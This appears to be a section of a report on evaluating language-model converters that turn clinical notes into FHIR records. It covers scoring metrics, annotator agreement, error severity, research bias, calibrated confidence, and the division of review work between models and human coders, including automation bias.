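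Routine data may also come from a different source than the note. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), a study of stroke records, hospital staff had used tables as well as written reports to produce the labels. Some labels therefore had no basis in the reports, and some facts in the reports had no label. In both cases, a model would lose points for reading the report correctly.

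Correcting the reference standard can change the result of a test. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, senior oncologists reviewed every case in which the open model gpt-oss:120b disagreed with the reference. They upheld the reference in 48 of 64 disagreements about metastases and 50 of 64 about response to treatment. With the corrected reference, the model met the study's standard for being no worse than humans at judging treatment response, which it had missed before.

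The reviewers did not know which answer came from the model, which was a sensible precaution. But reviewing only disagreements can only raise a model's score or leave it unchanged, because nobody looks for mistakes that both the model and the reference make. A hospital should also recheck a random sample of the answers on which the model and the reference agree.

### Precision, recall and whole notes

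Suppose a hospital tests a converter on five notes, starting with the example note. The reference standard for that note has seven facts, not counting the existing Patient resource. The converter gets five of them right, misses the penicillin reaction and records the embolism as active.

| Note | Facts in the reference | Facts in the output | Correct facts | Whole note correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
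| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | No |
| Total | 25 | 24 | 22 | 2 of 5 |

The usual measures follow from the totals:

- Precision = correct facts / facts in the output = 22/24 = 0.92
- Recall = correct facts / facts in the reference = 22/25 = 0.88
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90

The wrong embolism lowers both precision and recall, because the output contains a false fact and lacks the true one. The missing allergy lowers only recall.

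All-or-nothing scoring counts a note as correct only if every fact in it is right and nothing is missing or added. Here that score is 40%, although F1 is 0.90. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes a measure of this kind, the share of documents a system extracts correctly. All-or-nothing scoring penalizes long notes, but it is closer than F1 to what a doctor wants to know before relying on a record without opening the note.

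Annotators need to be scored too. Suppose two of them review the same 100 diagnoses and decide whether each is current for the patient.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| First annotator: no | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 90%, but much of that could be luck. Both answer "yes" 85% of the time, so two people guessing at those rates would agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of the diagnoses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

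kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.61 reflects a real weakness, because the annotators agreed on only half of the 20 diagnoses for which at least one of them answered "no". These 20 are the negated, past and family diagnoses that a converter is most likely to get wrong.

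In *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods* (Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues, 2025), three experts who annotated symptoms reached 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people.

Kappa requires a fixed list of items. When annotators have to find the facts themselves, nobody can count the passages that both ignored, so researchers measure overlap instead. Davidson and colleagues divided the number of annotations that two people shared by the number that either had made, and got an average of 0.85. An overlap of 0.85 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.92 (1.70/1.85) between two annotators, so a converter that scored 0.92 against one of them would agree with that person about as well as the other annotator did.

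### Correct answers that score zero

The best system on the challenge's continuing benchmark still scores well below 0.85. Songsiritat (2026), in *SNO-PI*, reports that it scored 0.539 on 18 October 2026, against 0.458 for the organisers' system, which is based on the 2024 winner. Much of the gap to 0.85 comes from real errors, mainly on concepts with few or no examples in the training notes, but some of it comes from the reference annotations.

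The annotators marked the abbreviation "pcp" every time it appeared in 32 notes and never in 38 others. Whether they marked the next occurrence of a phrase was better predicted by whether they had marked it elsewhere in the same note than by the phrase itself. This suggests that individual annotators had their own habits, which a converter can't learn from the medical content. Born and colleagues make the same objection to the original annotations, arguing that beyond a certain point a system can improve its score only by guessing which correct answers the annotators happened to include.

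Exact matching lowers scores further. If the reference code is for a staghorn calculus, a large branching kidney stone, a system that answers "kidney stone" gets zero, the same score as for an unrelated disease. In the Thai study by Tangchitnob and colleagues, SNOMED CT had two entries for the same stroke scale, one as an assessment scale and one as an observable entity. The reference could contain only one, so the other counted as wrong.

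The challenge also prohibited overlapping annotations. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a family history of "cancer—lung and liver". The annotator can link only "liver" to liver cancer, but has to choose between "lung" and "cancer—lung" for lung cancer. A system that selects the other span loses points even though it has interpreted the sentence correctly.

The scoring can also be too generous. In this benchmark, negated findings and family history get the same code as the patient's own findings, because the organisers left out context attributes to keep the task simple. A system that codes "Denies chest pain" as chest pain and "Mother breast ca" as breast cancer can get full marks. The benchmark is a good test of coding, but a hospital that chose a converter by this score alone would not know whether it handles negation and family history correctly, and the example note contains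 both.

A hospital running its own test should list the acceptable alternatives for each fact before it sees any output. Software can then convert equivalent records to a common form, so that, for example, a general fracture code plus "left hand" matches the combined code. The remaining mismatches are worth sorting by hand into codes that are too broad, too narrow or plainly wrong. The scoring must compare status fields as well as codes.

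### Compounding errors and small samples

Suppose a converter finds 95% of the facts, sets the right context for 95% of those, and assigns an acceptable code to 90% of the facts that are still correct. About 81% of the facts then come out fully correct (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90). If errors fall on facts at random, the chance that all seven facts in a seven-fact note are correct is 23%.

This multiplication is exact when each step's accuracy is measured only on facts that the earlier steps got right. If the hospital measured each step on a separate test set, it has to assume that the errors are independent. They may overlap, because an obscure abbreviation can cause errors at every step. With the same three figures, the true result could range from 80%, if no fact fails twice, to 90%, if the other errors all fall on facts that also have the wrong code. Scoring the finished output is safer, and the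 separate figures can then be used to decide what to improve. Songsiritat did this for SNO-PI and found that perfect selection among the existing candidate codes would have added about 0.30 to the score, compared with 0.06 for a perfect search and 0.12 for perfect detection of phrases.

Small samples are the other common problem. Suppose reviewers find no serious error in 30 letters. If the true rate of letters with a serious error is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^30, which equals 0.05 when *p* = 0.095. A converter that makes a serious error in nearly one letter in ten would therefore pass the test about once in 20 tries. One with an error rate of 5% would pass more than a fifth of the time. Among the Essen hospital's 140,000 discharge letters a year, a rate of 9.5% would mean about 13,300 with a serious error.

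The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean letters, so it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. Only letters in which the error could have occurred count toward that number. If only three of the 30 letters mention an allergy, and the converter records all three correctly, it could still be missing up to 63% of allergies. The test set therefore needs extra notes with allergies, but the hospital must leave these out, or give them less weight, when it estimates the overall error rate.

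The number of reports in a test matters more than the number of fields for judging how far the result might vary, because one unusual layout can cause dozens of errors in a single report. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) tested models on 6,651 annotated fields, but the fields came from 90 pathology reports.

### Which errors matter most

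F1 counts a missed penicillin reaction the same as a missed minor complaint. The tests of PIGEON, *Infherno* and *MedCase-Structured* counted errors but did not measure whether they harmed patients, so this report's ranking of errors is based on reasoning about how people use a record for direct care, not on documented injuries.

The missed allergy is probably the most dangerous error. A doctor treating the woman's chest infection orders amoxicillin, a penicillin. The prescribing software checks for an AllergyIntolerance, finds none and gives no warning. The note records only a rash from her earlier reaction, but the next could be worse. The doctor is unlikely to notice the omission on screen, because an allergy list with a missing entry looks like any other list. The main remaining safeguard is asking her about allergies, which fails if she is confused or unconscious.

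The next error is listing metformin as current. A doctor admitting her to hospital may continue everything on the medication list. The kidneys remove metformin from the body, so if hers haven't recovered, the drug can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare but sometimes fatal excess of acid in the blood. This error is easier to catch than a missing allergy because the entry is visible. A pharmacist may compare it with her kidney tests, and she may say she no longer takes the drug.

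If an embolism that was ruled out is recorded as active, a doctor could prescribe an anticoagulant, which prevents clots but can cause serious bleeding. If the patient later becomes breathless, a doctor might also blame the supposed clot and overlook another cause. Most doctors would look for the scan before starting treatment, and the scan report would contradict the record. The lack of an anticoagulant on her medication list would also suggest that the record is wrong.

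Recording the mother's cancer as the patient's usually causes harm more slowly. A doctor who sees breast cancer in the patient's history may suspect that new back pain comes from a tumour that has spread, and order scans she doesn't need. The record also loses her family history, which may matter when someone assesses her own risk. She can correct the mistake as soon as anyone mentions it, and the record will have no pathology report or cancer treatment to support the diagnosis.

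The ranking of errors depends on how the data will be used. In a breast cancer study, attributing a mother's disease to her daughter would rank first because it counts a healthy woman as having cancer, while a missed penicillin reaction might not affect the results. A hospital should set a separate limit for each serious error before the test. For missed allergies, it might require no failures in 300 notes that record an allergy.

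### How extraction errors distort research

Researchers may tolerate some random errors, but errors that are more common in one group than another can create a false result. Suppose 1,000 patients take drug A and 1,000 take drug B, and 100 in each group have the same side effect. One converter finds 80 of the cases in each group. Another finds 90 in the drug A group and 70 in the drug B group, perhaps because the clinics that prescribe drug B write shorter notes. Both converters have a recall of 80%, and both have a precision of 100% because neither reports any false cases. But with the second converter, drug A appears to carry a 29% higher risk of the side effect than drug B.

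*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes this argument in general terms. An estimate is unbiased only if the model's errors don't depend on the treatment, on whether the patient really had the side effect, or on other factors in the analysis. Different models make different errors, so a study's finding can also depend on which model the researchers chose.

Even errors that affect both groups equally can hide part of a real difference. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients taking drug A and 100 of 1,000 taking drug B have the side effect, so the risk is twice as high with drug A. A converter that finds 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients would report 200 and 125 cases, so the risk would appear only 1.6 times as high. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), which describes statistical software for such problems, confirms that random misclassification generally pushes estimates towards no effect,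 while errors linked to other variables can bias them unpredictably. Including more patients doesn't correct either kind of bias.

Researchers who buy extracted data often receive only summary accuracy figures. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) proves that these figures aren't enough for the Cox model, a common method for estimating how factors such as age or treatment affect the rate of an event such as death. Two systems with the same precision, recall and F1 can bias the model's results by different amounts.

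Sondhi proposes that the data supplier compare extracted values with true ones in a validation sample and publish the slope of the relationship. With a single factor, the researcher divides the estimated effect by this slope, so a slope of 0.8 corrects an estimate of 0.40 to 0.50. Cox models work on a logarithmic scale, so this changes the ratio between the two groups' death rates from 1.49 to 1.65. With several factors, a table of numbers replaces the slope, because an error in one factor can distort the estimate for another.

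The correction worked well on simulated data, but it is an approximation. It works better when extraction is accurate, and better for continuous measurements than for yes-or-no facts, which make up much of a clinical note. It also assumes that errors don't depend on the outcome, which could be false if patients who died had longer stays and therefore fuller notes.

### Comparing extracted data with human abstraction

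Much of the work on validating extracted data comes from cancer research, where trained staff called abstractors have long read charts and filled in databases by hand. The best-known framework is VALID, which Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, developed at Flatiron Health, an American oncology data company. It combines three kinds of test:

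- Accuracy for each variable, with expert abstractors as the comparison.
- Automatic checks for contradictions and implausible values.
- Repetition of a known analysis on the extracted data, to see whether the result is the same.

In *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer ... Dataset*, Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied VALID to model-extracted records of 373,524 patients with prostate cancer. Two people abstracted each chart in test sets of 349 to 500 patients, so the team could compare the model's errors with human errors. The model's F1 score was about 2% lower than the abstractors' for the date and diagnosis of the original cancer and of its spread, and 0.5% lower for whether the cancer had become resistant to hormone treatment.

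The implausible-value check measured the share of patients with more than one course of treatment for cancer that had spread but still responded to hormones. This share was 3.3% higher in the extracted data than in the abstracted data. Median survival was similar in both. For patients on one class of drug, it was 25.3 months in the extracted data and 24.4 months in the abstracted data. For another group, it was 15.8 and 15.9 months.

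These are good results, though the researchers work for the company that produces the dataset. Measuring the model against the disagreement between two people is fairer than expecting perfection. But Sondhi points out that matching survival curves don't guarantee correct results in an analysis that adjusts for several factors at once, because errors in those factors can interact. The company also runs the repeated analysis itself, so the result may not apply to a researcher's different question.

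An independent test on cancer registry data produced lower scores. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of five models with the entries that registrars at a North Carolina health system had made for 5,939 patients. The models received instructions but no examples. The best ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, reached F1 scores of about 0.8 for the grade, stage and side of the tumour. They gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment about 55% of the time, and a date within 30 days of it about 85% of the time.

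The date scores may be slightly too harsh. When the reports didn't establish an exact day, the better models typically gave only the month or year. The researchers counted such answers as invalid and therefore wrong, although FHIR would accept them. On the other hand, the team gave the models only reports dated from 60 days before the registry's date of diagnosis to a year after it, which is help that a converter working on new patients would not have.

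Dates are worth checking separately. Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* warns that a date only a few days off can put events out of sequence, even in data that scores well on each variable. In the example note, suppose the kidney injury began on 1 May and the woman stopped metformin on 3 May, written as "3/5". If a converter reads that as 5 March, a researcher would conclude that the injury began almost two months after she stopped the drug.

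A comparison of a language model with manual review should also use the same patients for both. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, physicians reviewed the records of 1,366 breast cancer patients, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet processed those of 1,734 others. Any difference in missing values between the two groups could come from the patients or their records as well as from the method.

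### Accuracy across patient groups

An average score can hide poor results for some patients, so Estevez and colleagues recommend calculating accuracy separately for each demographic group. In Thakkar and colleagues' tests, a rule-based system generally performed better across race and gender than two fine-tuned Llama models from 2023 and 2024. However, the groups were very small. Going by the published percentages, the notes for this comparison came from about 150 patients, including about ten Asian and six Hispanic patients.

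Newer results are no more conclusive. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* reports a precision of 0.95 for both men and women with Llama 3.3 70B. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B had an F1 score of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Another of the study's datasets included only one Asian and two Black patients, and the researchers caution against firm conclusions about fairness. There is some reason to suspect that small models are less consistent across patient groups, but little evidence yet about the models hospitals would choose today.

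Privacy rules can prevent researchers from comparing accuracy across patient groups. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* could not test whether accuracy differed by ethnicity, language or care-home residence, because notes could not be linked to patient details. It also cites research showing that doctors' documentation can vary with a patient's race. Annotators worked from the same notes as the converter, so if doctors write less about some patients' symptoms, a converter could match the reference standard perfectly and still produce poorer records for those patients.

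A hospital can include more notes from smaller groups, as it would for allergies. If it tests only 12 notes from one group and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors for that group could still be as high as 22%.

### Diagnosing from FHIR instead of text

Another way to test a conversion is to see whether people or software can use the result as well as the original. For 95 of their converted case reports, Bui Muti and colleagues asked three models for the diagnosis, once from the original text and once from the FHIR version with the diagnosis hidden. The first number in each cell below is how many cases the model diagnosed correctly from text, and the second is how many from FHIR.

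| Model | No examples in the prompt | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62 / 58 | 71 / 49 | 71 / 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 / 50 | 62 / 51 | 60 / 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65 / 51 | 66 / 52 | 63 / 56 |

The three models did worse with FHIR in all nine comparisons. The smallest difference, four cases, could easily be chance, but the largest, 22 cases, could not. The comparisons all use the same 95 cases, so they aren't independent confirmations. Newer versions of all three models exist.

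Lost information could explain much of the difference. Anything the extraction step missed was absent from the FHIR version, and the converter did not fully represent how an illness developed over time, which is often important for a diagnosis. To hide the answer, software deleted the diagnosis and its synonyms, and then a language model removed abbreviations and implied conclusions from the remaining text. The model could have deleted useful clues as well.

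The format seems to matter too. GPT-5.4 diagnosed 58 cases correctly from FHIR without an example but only 49 with one. The patients' records were the same, so lost information can't explain the drop. A worked example in FHIR is long and repetitive, and it may have distracted the model from the case it was diagnosing. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 51 to 56 with five examples, possibly because they helped it learn to read the format, but a change of five cases is too small to be sure.

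A further test could separate the two causes. Ordinary code could turn each FHIR record back into plain sentences without adding anything, and the models could diagnose the cases from those sentences. If their accuracy returned to the level for the original text, the format caused the drop. If it stayed low, the conversion must have lost something the models needed. A hospital could run the same test on its own converter, using questions its doctors ask. Until then, it should give any diagnostic software the original note along with the FHIR record.

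## Dividing the work between models and human reviewers

Even a good converter makes some errors, so a hospital has to decide which entries people will check and how. Human coders, the obvious standard for comparison, also make mistakes, and reviewers miss some of the errors in the entries they check.

### Human coding as the baseline

A clinical coder has to read the record and decide which conditions count for that stay. According to *Automated clinical coding*, a coder in Scotland's National Health Service handles about 60 cases a day, at seven to eight minutes each. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 22 minutes per inpatient record in Taiwan. At those speeds, coding the Essen hospital's 140,000 discharge letters would take roughly 17,500 to 51,000 hours a year, or 11 to 32 full-time coders working 1,600 hours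 each. This would produce mainly diagnosis and procedure codes, without the drug doses and allergies that a record for direct care needs.

The accuracy of human coding varies a lot. *Automated clinical coding* reports an average of about 83% for the United Kingdom, from studies that ranged from 50% to 98%. In much of Scandinavia, junior doctors do the coding and medical secretaries check it. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) cites official reviews that found wrong main diagnoses in 22% of Swedish hospital cancer care and in up to 40% of selected Norwegian records on lung disease.

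Coders also disagree with one another, especially in SNOMED CT. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025), two rheumatologists coded the same lines from the diagnosis lists in English outpatient letters. They chose exactly the same codes for 73% of lines overall, but for only 8% of lines that needed several codes, such as "Anxiety and depression". Most differences were small, since 95% of the paired answers were within three steps of each other in the SNOMED CT hierarchy.

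On average, the two rheumatologists exactly matched the codes agreed by a panel 78% of the time, compared with 62% for a commercial program. This comparison favours the rheumatologists because both sat on the panel. The program and the rheumatologists sometimes made different mistakes. For "Mild colitis", one rheumatologist chose "Disorder of colon", which the panel found too vague, while the program correctly chose "Colitis".

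Professional coders may do no better. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* cites a comparison in which three coding companies agreed on concepts only 33% of the time.

### The Seoul study

*Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*, published in October 2026, directly compares people, software and the two together. Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital took 2,261 short texts from a form on which doctors justify classifying a hospital stay as complex. The median text is two words long. For example, "ESKD on NIPD" describes kidney failure treated with overnight dialysis.

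Three professional coders first assigned SNOMED CT codes using only the official browser. About four months later, they coded the same texts with help from an agent. The agent translated Korean and expanded abbreviations with GPT-4 Turbo, then used an embedding search to list the 20 closest concepts. The coders could accept any of these or search for others. In the agent-only condition, the ranked list was used as the answer.

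A separate panel of three coders, later joined by a physician, agreed on the reference codes without knowing which study condition a suggested code came from.

| Measure | Human only | Agent only | Agent-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code correct | 83.7% | 70.1% | 86.8% |
| At least one of the first five correct | 86.9% | 87.4% | 90.0% |
| Reference codes found in the first five | 64.2% | 73.4% | 68.6% |
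| Total time per text | 1.57 min | 0.19 min | 0.72 min |
| Overlap between coders' codes | 0.915 | – | 0.639 |

Assistance raised the accuracy of the first code by 3.1 percentage points and cut the average time per coder for the whole set from 59.2 to 27.3 hours. About seven of those hours were the agent's processing time, so the coders' own time fell by about two thirds.

The agent alone found more of the reference codes than the coders did, whether or not they had help. But it always listed five guesses, which would be inappropriate in a medical record, and this measure didn't penalize the wrong ones.

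The averages hide large differences between the three coders:

| Coder | First code correct, alone / assisted | Reference codes found, alone / assisted | Codes entered with assistance | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.6% / 83.9% | 65.9% / 62.7% | 2,634 | 51.7% |
| B | 85.2% / 90.7% | 64.2% / 67.1% | 2,540 | 53.1% |
| C | 83.2% / 85.8% | 62.6% / 76.0% | 3,723 | 57.0% |

Coder A found fewer of the reference codes with assistance than without. The instructions were to enter every code that applied, but coders A and B each missed at least 38% of the 4,264 reference codes, even if everything they entered was correct. Omissions were therefore a bigger problem than wrong first codes.

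The fall in agreement is harder to interpret. Overlap is the number of codes both coders entered divided by the number either entered. The researchers suggest that coders chose different codes because the agent's list included several valid ones for the same text. That may explain part of the fall, but overlap also fell from 0.969 to 0.836 for texts with a single reference code, where two different codes can't both match the reference. Coder C also entered over 40% more codes than either colleague, which lowers overlap even when the shared codes are right.

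An older study, Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018), *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, found the opposite effect, with code suggestions increasing agreement among six medical experts. Suggestions based on earlier expert choices may draw coders towards the same code, while 20 search results give them more ways to differ. A hospital that needs uniform data for research should measure agreement as well as accuracy.

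The Seoul design has several weaknesses. All three coders worked without help first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, although they probably remembered few of the texts after a four-month gap. They reported their own times in the first condition, while software recorded their times in the second. If they overstated their unaided time by a quarter, the true saving would be 42% instead of 54%, which is still large. The panel and the coders also worked at the same hospital under the same guidance, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

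GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and in this system it only prepared the text. No language model chose among the candidates. The agent-only score of 70.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would do alone. The study also didn't test whether people could find facts in a long note, because each text was already separated from the rest of the record.

### Other trials of assisted coding

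Other trials also found gains, though these varied. In the Scandinavian trial by Chomutare and colleagues, 15 participants coded 20 discharge summaries each. Code suggestions cut the median time for longer notes by 46% but made no clear difference for shorter ones. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on longer notes and from 60% to 70% on shorter ones, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

By contrast, an earlier test with eight coders, *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, found that suggestions raised the median F1 score from 0.832 to 0.922 but saved no time. The lowest scorer improved from 0.652 to 0.892, while the highest scorer fell slightly, from 0.980 to 0.951. Suggestions may help weaker coders most, though eight people are too few to be sure.

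Dai and colleagues ran a larger trial in routine hospital work. For 13 weeks in late 2024, ten coders in Taiwan rotated between manual coding and three AI models, and completed 10,688 usable records. All three models saved time. The researchers report that accuracy was maintained, but in the main text they compare the workflows only on time and satisfaction, not on the accuracy of the final codes. It is therefore unclear whether the coders were faster because the suggestions were good or because the coders checked less.

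Reviewers also need to be able to add codes that the models miss. In the trial, the models never produced the code for a personal history of COVID-19, because it did not appear in their training data from 2019 to 2021.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it, or to overlook something because the computer didn't flag it. The most relevant experiment predates current language models. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 medical students and graduates label clinical concepts in hospital notes using suggestions that included deliberate errors.

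In the first stage, participants selected a phrase and saw ten possible codes. They mostly used the list sensibly, searching further in only 17% of cases when it contained the correct code and in more than 80% when the software couldn't find a difficult code. When the researchers removed a correct code that the software would normally have found, the group that saw these weakened lists got 53% of those items right, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some people settled for a related code, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram.

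In the second stage, the software had already marked many phrases and filled in their codes, and participants could accept each one with a click. The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong codes, with a range of 8% to 58%. Ten people accepted a code for "persistence", meaning mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. The person who accepted 58% had been more accurate than average in the first stage, so their skill didn't protect them from accepting wrong codes.

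Prefilled answers also made people less likely to notice what was missing. Participants with suggestions marked 58% of the harder concepts that the software had left out, while those without suggestions marked 74%. The group without suggestions had only three people, but comparing each group with its own first-stage results supports the same conclusion. Participants who received suggestions did worse on such concepts than they had in the first stage, while the others improved slightly. In the exit survey, however, participants said prefilled answers had made the remaining concepts easier to find.

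This was a low-stakes experiment, and people may be more careful with real patients, but evidence from another medical task is more worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

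These results are consistent with the gains in Seoul. The Seoul coders chose from a list of candidates, as in Levy and colleagues' first stage, and found 21% of their codes outside it. A converter that presents a finished Bundle for approval is closer to the second stage, so the Seoul results probably overstate how safe that kind of review would be.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer's screen should show each field beside the source quotation saved during extraction. *EndoExtract* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for ultrasound reports on endometriosis. One click opens the original report with the relevant passage highlighted, so the reviewer can also read the text around it.

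The tool requires people to check only five fields that need interpretation, such as the type of endometriosis. More than 150 numerical fields don't require review. The team based this division on interviews with two research assistants, who trusted numbers more than descriptions. But their trust doesn't show that the numerical fields are accurate, and a number can still be ambiguous, as in "Hb 9.8", which lacks a unit. A hospital should count the errors in each field before it stops checking any of them.

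Four experts who assessed the tool liked the highlighting, but there was concern that it could encourage people to skim and miss errors. They also wanted the tool to mark empty fields clearly. An empty allergy field, for example, should show whether the converter found a statement that the patient has no allergies or found nothing.

Reviewers sometimes need to know where a sentence came from as well as what it says. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, seven cancer research teams used a tool that extracts data from patient records. Only two of their fourteen tasks worked without major revision, partly because the clinicians trusted some notes more than others and found this hard to express in a prompt. The review screen should therefore show each note's date, type and author, so a reviewer can see, for example, that an entry for metformin comes from an old medication list.

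For facts where an error could be serious, the interface could show the sentence and several candidate codes without preselecting one. Levy and colleagues also suggest planting known errors and telling reviewers when they accept one. The hospital could then estimate how many errors its reviewers catch, but the software would have to remove every planted error before saving the record.

### Referring uncertain entries

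Checking every entry is expensive, so many systems accept the ones with high confidence and refer the rest to a person. This works only if the confidence figures have been compared with real results. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 entries, and finds the following:

| Model's stated confidence | Entries | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| 95% | 300 | 264 | 88% |
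| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The hospital wants no more than 3% errors among the entries it accepts without review. Only the first group meets this limit. The first two groups together contain 48 errors in 900 entries, or 5.3%. Based on the stated confidence, they would contain only 21 errors, or 2.3%, and the hospital could accept both.

Calibration replaces the model's stated confidence levels with ones that match observed accuracy, so "95%" becomes 88% in this example. A common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of entries. Here it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.7 percentage points.

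Before correction, some models' confidence matches their accuracy much more closely than others'. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), which tested claims that a clinical finding was present or absent, correction reduced the error in Claude Haiku 4.5's stated confidence from 1.4 points to 0.2. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the study used the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, and correction reduced the error from 4.8 points to 0.2. On medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found gaps between confidence and accuracy of over 40 points for the small model Phi-3-Mini and under 10 for GPT-4o. Token probabilities were usually more reliable than the confidence the models stated in words. Those models are old, but a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers may face the same problem.

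A well-calibrated score can still be useless for choosing what to review. If a model gives every entry a confidence of 95% and is right 95% of the time, the score is perfectly calibrated but can't separate correct entries from incorrect ones. Average figures can also hide poor calibration for rare conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which poor calibration made selective referral harmful for under-represented conditions, even though the overall error looked small. A hospital should therefore check calibration separately for allergies and other critical facts.

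*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of financial documents, uses held-out examples to set the threshold for accepting a field. The method keeps the error rate among accepted fields below a chosen limit, at a stated confidence level. This guarantee depends on new documents resembling the held-out examples, so a new note template or a different model would require recalibration.

Confidence in a model's decision can also be based on past reviews. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) applies this to cancer treatment, where a model decides whether a change of drugs begins a new line of therapy. The more often clinicians have upheld the model's decision for a similar change, the higher the confidence. Reviewers see the patients with the least certain decisions first, and the method estimates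 how many errors remain among the others. However, if reviewers routinely approve the same mistake, the system will become more confident in it.

A person should review some entries whatever their score. For direct care, these would include allergies, changes to medication, and diagnoses that the note excludes or attributes to a relative.

### Audits and omissions

Referral doesn't reveal errors among the entries that the model was sure about, so people also need to check a random sample of accepted entries. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset taken from hospital discharge summaries, three doctors compared extracted items with the source text. The team calculated the sample size in advance and stopped changing the software before the final check. A standard formula for the sample size is:

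n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the expected error rate and *d* is the acceptable margin of error, at 95% confidence. For an expected rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the hospital needs 753 entries, drawn from different notes.

The auditors will miss errors too. In an audit for *Dementia-R1* (2026), a clinician checked 600 test scores extracted from 200 random notes and found 98.5% correct. If the clinician caught only 80% of the wrong scores, the true error rate would be about 1.9% rather than 1.5%. It also helps to record the type of error. The mistakes in the wider audit included scores assigned to the wrong visit and scores invented when the note only named the test. The first type requires better handling of dates, and the second requires a check against the source quotation.

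Referring low-confidence entries to a reviewer or auditing entries can't find a fact that the converter missed, because a missing fact has no entry or confidence score. Someone has to search the note itself. *Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records* shows how to record the result, counting missing codes separately from wrong and imprecise ones.

Reviewers should search the note, at least for critical facts, before they see the converter's entries, because prefilled answers seem to make omissions harder to notice. Software can help by looking for words such as "allergy", "rash" and "stopped", or a second model can list only allergies and medication changes. Any fact found this way but missing from the Bundle would go to a reviewer. Two models may miss the same unusual wording, so people should still read some complete notes.

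### Review time and remaining errors

Suppose a hospital converts 1,000 notes containing 10,500 facts. The converter produces 10,000 entries, of which 500 are wrong, and omits another 500 facts. A reviewer takes 20 seconds to check an entry and catches 80% of the wrong ones, roughly the median in Levy and colleagues' experiment.

With selective review, the hospital sends the 2,000 least certain entries to human reviewers. Because the confidence scores help identify errors, these entries include 350 of the 500 wrong ones. A separate search for omissions takes one minute per note and finds 60% of the missing facts.

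| Review plan | Hours | Wrong entries left | Missing facts left | Total errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Selective | 11.1 | 220 | 500 | 720 |
| Selective, with search for omissions | 27.8 | 220 | 200 | 420 |
| Every entry | 55.6 | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Every entry, with search for omissions | 72.2 | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Reviewers who check only the first 2,000 entries and also search for omissions leave fewer errors than reviewers who check all 10,000 entries without searching for omissions, and they take half the time. Reviewers correct about 25 errors an hour when checking the first 2,000 entries, 18 an hour when searching for omissions, and fewer than three an hour when checking the other 8,000 entries.

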